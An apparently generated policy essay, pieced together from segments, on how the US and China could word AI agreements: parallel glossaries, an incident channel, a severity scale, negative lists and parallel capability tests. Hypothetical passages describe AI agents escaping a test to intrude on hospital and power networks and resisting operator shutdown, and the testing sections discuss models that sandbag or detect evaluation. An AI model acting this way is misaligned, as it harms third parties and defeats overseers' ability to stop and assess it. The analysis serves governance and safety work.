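| Agreed term with no test | No AI may launch nuclear weapons by itself | Both sides | A way to check |

Secret criteria can be exact without giving companies a number to stay below, which is also why tax authorities do not publish everything that prompts an audit. But a foreign government cannot tell whether officials are applying a fixed rule or making one up for each case. The two governments could share their criteria privately, although each would have to trust the other not to help its own companies avoid them.

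A definition would not help with the main rule in the nuclear statement, which both sides already understand but cannot check.

Vague terms are the easiest of the three to improve, and the parties do not have to agree on a single meaning. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue wrote parallel American and Chinese glossaries so that each side would know exactly what the other meant. Their governments could do the same with "human control". Each would keep its own definition, but neither could later claim to be surprised by the other's.

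Agreeing on a shared definition of meaningful human control will be difficult until each side knows what it means by the term. Jiang called for such a definition four months after writing, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, that researchers still needed to study real military uses of AI to learn what this control looks like in practice.

### Deciding whether to report an intrusion

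The channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 needs some precision, because each government has to know what it means when the other sends nothing through it. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes such arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other. These measures have no enforcement, so the wording doesn't have to be precise enough to prove a violation.

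Northland and Southland are two invented countries. A company in Northland is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes from the test and breaks into the network of a Southland hospital group. It copies thousands of passwords over 30 hours but damages nothing. The company tells Northland's government. Southland's security staff notice the intruder, see that it works too fast to be human, and trace it to Northland.

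Suppose the two governments have a vague rule that they must notify each other of "AI incidents that threaten national security". Officials in Northland decide that a private company's failed test, which hurt nobody, does not qualify. Officials in Southland see the same event as an attack on hospitals and think it obviously does. When no message arrives, they conclude that Northland has failed to report it, suspect that Northland's military is behind the attack, and use the channel to demand an explanation. Northland regards the demand as a false alarm and takes two days to answer.

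A precise rule might require each government to notify the other if an AI agent in its territory enters a network in the other country without permission, and without a person approving that step. The rule could cover the sectors Jiang named, which are energy, finance and healthcare, and set a deadline of 24 hours after the government learns of the intrusion. Northland would then have to report the hospital intrusion even if its officials thought it was unimportant.

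The precise rule would also cover some minor incidents and miss some serious ones. Northland would have to report a travel-booking agent that used an old password to open the wrong account at a Southland bank. It would not have to report an agent that took over the cranes at a Southland port, because ports are not on the list. A company could also avoid the rule by having an employee approve every step without reading it.

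The table gives invented figures for a year in which agents from each country break into the other's networks 200 times. Ten of those intrusions are dangerous, meaning the victim might mistake them for a deliberate attack. A false alarm is a report of an intrusion that was not dangerous.

| Rule | Reports sent | Dangerous intrusions not reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, as Northland reads it | 3 | 8 | 1 |
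| Vague rule, as Southland reads it | 150 | 1 | 141 |
| Precise rule | 30 | 2 | 22 |

Southland's reading misses the fewest dangerous intrusions, but Southland would send Northland about three reports a week, almost all trivial, and Northland's staff might stop reading them carefully. Southland would receive only three reports all year and could reasonably suspect Northland of hiding something. The precise rule misses two dangerous intrusions, but both sides would know what kinds of event it left out and could add ports to the list the following year.

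Whatever the wording, an intrusion that nobody notices will go unreported. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model against 30 companies and government agencies. CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic caught them only because they were using its own platform, where a team watches for abuse. CNAS expects the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. Governments would also have little reason to report attacks they ordered.

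A clear rule would not guarantee a quick answer either. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond, according to War on the Rocks. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Baptista and Chen quote Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days.

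A precise rule might shorten the delay a little, because a junior officer could check an event against a list without making a political judgment. Even this check would be too slow for the crisis Jiang fears most, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

### Sceptics in Washington and Beijing

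Some critics in Washington doubt that talks with China are worth having, however the two sides word their agreements. As a ChinaFile contributor summarises their view, Beijing has a long history of dissembling in arms control and military talks, and will use AI talks as "performative cover" to complain about export controls. The contributor concedes that this may be true and adds that any agreement would be hard to verify. Chinese officials did raise the controls at the Geneva meeting, which supports the critics' view. A vague agenda makes such complaints easier because almost anything, including access to chips, can count as part of "AI risk".

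There is suspicion in Beijing that American safety definitions are a means of holding China back. Asia Times reported that before Xi's September visit to Washington, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see any pressure to restrict its open-source models as a backdoor attempt to make it less competitive.

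American officials have given the Chinese sceptics some evidence. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants stricter export controls and also hopes that safety talks will lead to agreements placing "some constraints on China's development of AI". McGuire would accept modest limits on American AI too, and wants to keep export controls out of the talks. But a Chinese official who heard both proposals from the same person might not believe they were separate. Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that could have helped Chinese organisations find weaknesses in their own software. It had security reasons, but the refusal left China exposed to a danger that selected American organisations could prepare for.

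Both groups of sceptics have reason to dislike vague wording, because it lets Beijing bring chips into safety discussions and lets Washington describe a commercial restriction as a safety measure. Precise wording might not satisfy them either, because a government can choose an exact limit that mainly affects its rival, such as a ban on releasing the weights of any model above a certain hacking score.

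A narrow subject may reassure rival governments more than a precise definition alone. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren studied earlier arrangements between the two countries, including regular military talks on safety at sea. They found that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A dialogue about reports of runaway AI agents in hospital networks would be narrower than one about "AI risk". It would leave little room to argue about chips and would not require either country to hold back a model.

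## What could rivals agree on next?

The United States and China could most realistically agree on when to warn each other about an AI accident, and on a short list of targets that neither will attack with AI. For this they would need to define events, which leave evidence, but would not have to agree on estimates of risk. A test that both countries run in the same way would be more valuable because it could give them a threshold to apply in practice, but China could not check the results for American models that it cannot download. It would be hardest to agree on which threats are serious enough to justify slowing AI development.

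| Proposal | What the two sides must define | Who could check | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel glossaries | Their own terms, separately | Anyone who reads both | Some freedom to reinterpret its words later |
| Incident dialogue | An "incident" and a deadline for reporting it | The affected country, if it notices | Privacy about its companies' failures |
| Severity scale | The levels | Both, from records of the event | Control over how it describes an accident |
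| Negative lists | Forbidden acts and protected sectors | The victim, though it may not know who attacked | Some targets for its own hackers |
| Narrow definition of a security threat | A dangerous capability and a test for it | Depends on the test | Some speed, and for China perhaps some open-weight releases |
| Parallel tests | The task, the budget and the number of attempts | The other side for open-weight models, no outsider for private ones | Secrecy about what its models can do |

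### Two glossaries

The easiest of these proposals is already under way. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have been publishing parallel glossaries since 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the two teams compared definitions that their own governments' agencies had published, rather than looking for a "lowest common denominator" definition of each term. They began with six terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2024.

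The teams returned to Munich a year later to discuss AI risks. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they exchanged 20 terms and each defined nine of them. The work is slow even though neither team has to persuade the other. The American glossary, which Brookings (2024) updates as the talks continue, gained nine terms that March and only one more in the following ten months.

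The entries for "meaningful human control" show what the method can achieve. The American entry has three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. Their training, and the weapon's design and testing, must give them effective control over it. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They take it to mean that a person confirms what the system is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes.

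The American experts care most about how much the person overseeing a weapon knows, while the Chinese experts care most about when that person steps in. In an earlier example, an officer marked an area on a map and let drones attack any tank inside it. This could satisfy the American entry if the officer is well trained and knows that the area contains only enemy tanks, but it would fail the Chinese entry because nobody confirms each target. An untrained officer who approves every strike after glancing at a blurred image would satisfy the Chinese entry but fail the American one. A negotiator who had read both entries would know which part of a joint rule the other side was likely to resist.

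Neither entry binds a government. The Chinese experts' interpretation even seems stricter than the paper China gave UN negotiators in 2022, which accepts highly autonomous weapons if people can intervene at any time.

The American glossary also shows that Americans disagree about what "catastrophic risk" means. By its definition, an event must permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. In the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, more than a million times the 51 casualties that would meet California's threshold. The definition comes from a book about American defence planning in the 1960s. Chinese officials who used the glossary to interpret an American proposal on "catastrophic risk" would think the proposal concerned something close to nuclear war.

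### A standing dialogue on incidents

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September still lacks a definition of an incident. Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, propose a standing dialogue that could supply one. Participants would agree on definitions and categories, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two countries would introduce the dialogue in stages.

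Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. The agreement has lasted more than 25 years, but with interruptions. China cancelled the meetings in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings resumed in 2024. This record is good evidence that narrow talks can survive, but weaker evidence that they will work in a crisis.

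Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, try to reduce that weakness by putting the AI channel in civilian agencies, which they expect political disputes to disrupt less. They suggest the State Department on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Chinese counterpart could be the Foreign Ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration. Calls on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for an AI agent spreading between networks. Elmgren and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges, so that the channel works when it is needed.

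They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. They would also use other channels to handle attacks clearly attributable to a government.

This definition is probably too narrow. In the invented case of Northland and Southland, Northland's officials could reasonably decide that the break-in at the hospital group, which damaged nothing, did not require an urgent, large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh also want to keep arguments about responsibility out of the channel. But the most useful thing Northland could tell Southland is that one of its own companies caused the intrusion by accident. The rules could let a government explain its own country's part in an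 incident but not accuse the other country.

Participation would be voluntary, and nobody could check whether a government had reported everything it knew. But a victim that detected an intrusion could compare its own records with the other side's account during the review. After several incidents, it would know roughly how far to trust those accounts. Elmgren and Koh think Beijing may join without demanding concessions, because it has its own reasons to worry. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

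A more practical problem is that it is unclear whom each government should call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, but finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other countries about reducing AI risks. A Chinese official who called CAISI about an AI incident might reach someone who understood it but had no authority to act. China has a similar problem, though it is structured differently.

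### A severity scale

A severity scale would help the people running the channel decide how urgently to respond. Nuclear regulators have had one since 1990. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below, with Chernobyl and Fukushima at the top. It also covers near misses, so an event can receive a low rating if safeguards failed but nobody was hurt.

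An AI version with three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the AI system has done | What its home government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Got past a limit its operator set, without entering anyone else's computers | Includes the event in a yearly summary |
| 2 | Entered a computer system in the other country without permission, without hurting anyone or stopping an essential service | Notifies the other government within 24 hours |
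| 3 | Killed or seriously injured someone in the other country, stopped an essential service there for at least an hour, or kept running there for 24 hours after its operator tried to stop it | Notifies the other government within one hour, and reviews the event with it later |

Suppose an energy trading firm tells an AI agent to improve its price forecasts. The agent guesses a password, enters a power company's network in the other country and reads maintenance records for six hours. It also gains access to the controls of two power stations but does not use them. The firm then notices and switches it off. This is a Level 2 event. If the agent had shut down one of the power stations and left a city without electricity for two hours, the event would have been Level 3.

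Some officials would want to put the original event at Level 3 as well, because only the agent's own behaviour prevented a blackout. The nuclear scale allows for this, since an event's rating can depend on how many safeguards were left. With AI, the two governments would argue about what an agent might have done, so a first version should probably count only what it did, which they could establish from the two companies' records.

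Governments would rate their own accidents, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japanese officials first put the Fukushima accident at Level 4 and took a month to raise it to Level 7. An AI scale would need provisional ratings that a government could raise later without being accused of concealment. Companies would also fear opponents quoting an official rating in court, which is a reason to share ratings only among governments.

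Some Chinese experts favour a common scheme. In a chapter of the report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), Sun Chenghao calls for risk tiers and classifications that many countries could accept. A reply from Tsinghua CISS to an article by Melanie Sisson of Brookings repeats her warning that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis involving AI. An incident scale avoids that difficulty because it rates events that have already happened, but it would not help the two governments decide which models are likely to cause a Level 3 event.

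### Lists of forbidden acts

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the Chinese and US governments identify protected kinds of infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. They could agree on such a list without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. The list would also stay useful for longer than a capability test, because cutting off a hospital's power will be just as harmful when models improve.

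Experts on both sides already name similar sectors to protect. Brookings lists hospitals, dams, water treatment, power grids and air traffic control as areas of mutual vulnerability. Jiang's list also includes power and healthcare, so those two would be an easy place to start.

The forbidden act needs more careful wording than the target. A ban on "attacking" a power grid might or might not cover an AI agent that breaks in and only reads files. A clearer entry would be "No AI agent may change or disable the control system of a power station or hospital in the other country." This would still permit spying, as both governments would probably insist.

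A victim could usually tell that someone had changed its controls, but proving who did it and whether they used AI would be much harder. A hacker could also evade the rule by having an AI agent prepare the attack and then carrying out the last step themselves. A ban on the act itself, with or without AI, would close that gap but require both militaries to give up more.

That would be a real sacrifice. In 2024, American agencies accused Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, of hiding in US energy and water systems to prepare for a future conflict. China denied it. If each military regards the other's power grid as a wartime target, they might accept at most a list that applies only in peacetime.

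Xiao presents negative lists as a way to prevent misuse by non-state actors, but criminals and terrorists would ignore them. The lists would mainly restrain governments, unless each government also promised to investigate criminal attacks launched from its territory. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political and recommends against imposing new sanctions just before talks. Some American officials would see that as a concession made in return for talks, much like the exchange of chips for safety talks that Singer warned against.

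### A narrow definition of a security threat

The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to write a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" first and widen it later, but it does not suggest a wording. A first version might cover only "a model that can shut down a well-defended power grid without human help". This would postpone harder disputes over political content or AI self-awareness, and agreeing on one clear case would show that the two sides can write a definition together.

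A narrow definition could do harm, however. The phrase comes from a Chinese state broadcaster's contrast between security threats and mere technological competition, so anything the definition leaves out might seem to be only competition. If the definition covered only attacks on power grids and the United States objected to a model that helps people make biological weapons, China could dismiss the objection as commercial. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the two sides have not yet decided how to treat dangers outside the definition.

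Both governments would also have to agree each time the definition was widened, so whichever one benefited from the narrow version could block the change. A fixed review date would put some pressure on them to agree but could not force them to.

The larger difficulty is that the Center wants the definition to identify threats that would require both countries to slow development of the most advanced AI. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". The Center hopes that Chinese cooperation might change the US position, and it might. But companies and governments will fight much harder over the definition if it can stop a training run than if it leads to a phone call.

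The technical exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend seem a more realistic place to start. The governments could first use a narrow definition to decide what their experts discuss, then attach a stronger consequence to it once they had applied it to a few real cases. The first case could be the attack on Hugging Face, since the Center wants American officials to brief the Chinese on it and take questions.

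### The same test in two countries

Under parallel testing, each government would run the same evaluation on its own country's models and tell the other only the result, so neither would have to hand over a model. Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly as models improve. The Center for American Progress notes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities.

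A simulated attack on a company network, like the British one, would be a good first test. The two sides could agree on its terms, including whether the model's safeguards are on, and then each run it on an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3. If one laboratory recorded five successes in 50 attempts and the other 25, they would know that their methods differed, without either having revealed a secret. The American and Soviet teams that measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 gained confidence in their method in a similar way.

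After that, each side would test its private models and send the other a single sentence, such as "Our most capable model completed the attack in at least one of 50 attempts." The receiving government would learn whether the model had crossed an agreed line, but not how the model works.

These statements would be easier to check for Chinese models than for American ones. Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American evaluators could download one after its release and repeat the test. Chinese evaluators could not do this with a private model from OpenAI or Anthropic. They might accept results from a neutral laboratory that had access to it, perhaps in Singapore. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists staff of Alibaba, Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic among its participants, and Xiao wants more technical meetings in third countries. But American companies would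 have to let the laboratory test unreleased models, and their government might object.

Sharing a test can also make its results unreliable. A developer that wants its model to look harmless could train it to fail the known tasks while leaving its hacking ability intact. If the solutions leaked into training data by accident, a weak model could look dangerous because it had memorised the answers. One remedy is for each side to write half of the tasks and reveal them only when testing begins. If a country's model then failed nearly every task its own side wrote but succeeded at most of the other side's, evaluators would have good reason to suspect that someone had trained it to fail. Both sides would have to keep writing new tasks, which is expensive.

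A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Realistic tests reduce this problem but cannot eliminate it, so the two sides should treat a result as the minimum a model can do. Completing the attack shows that a model is capable of it, but a failure could reflect either inability or deliberate underperformance. Exchanging results would therefore be much better at confirming that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe.

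A detailed biology test could show a rival's scientists, or a thief, which steps in making a weapon are hardest and how to get past them. Xiao sees both cyberattacks and biological misuse as logical starting points for cooperation, but cyber tests are safer to share because the target can be an invented network. Biology tests could use harmless organisms that require similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory tasks. This would protect the most sensitive details but leave more doubt about whether success on the test would carry over to making a real weapon.

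Even a one-sentence result gives a rival information. If the United States reported that an unreleased model could break into a well-defended network, Chinese officials would learn that their rival might soon have a powerful new weapon, and they might speed up their own work. This risk is much smaller for models already on sale, because companies and government institutes often publish such results anyway. The first exchanges could therefore cover only models that companies have released or are about to release, although this would leave out the private models that may be the most dangerous.

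An open-weight model that fails to complete a hacking test before its release in March might complete it in September, after users have removed its safeguards, added better tools or trained it further. Testers could allow for this by switching off the safeguards, using the best tools available and treating a near success as a warning.

If developers had to withhold the weights of any model that carried out a successful attack in the test, Chinese companies would be affected most. Open-weight models can also help defenders, and Xiao points out that one from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. In a first agreement, the two governments could require developers to run the test before release and could exchange the results, but each government would decide what to do about a model that succeeds.
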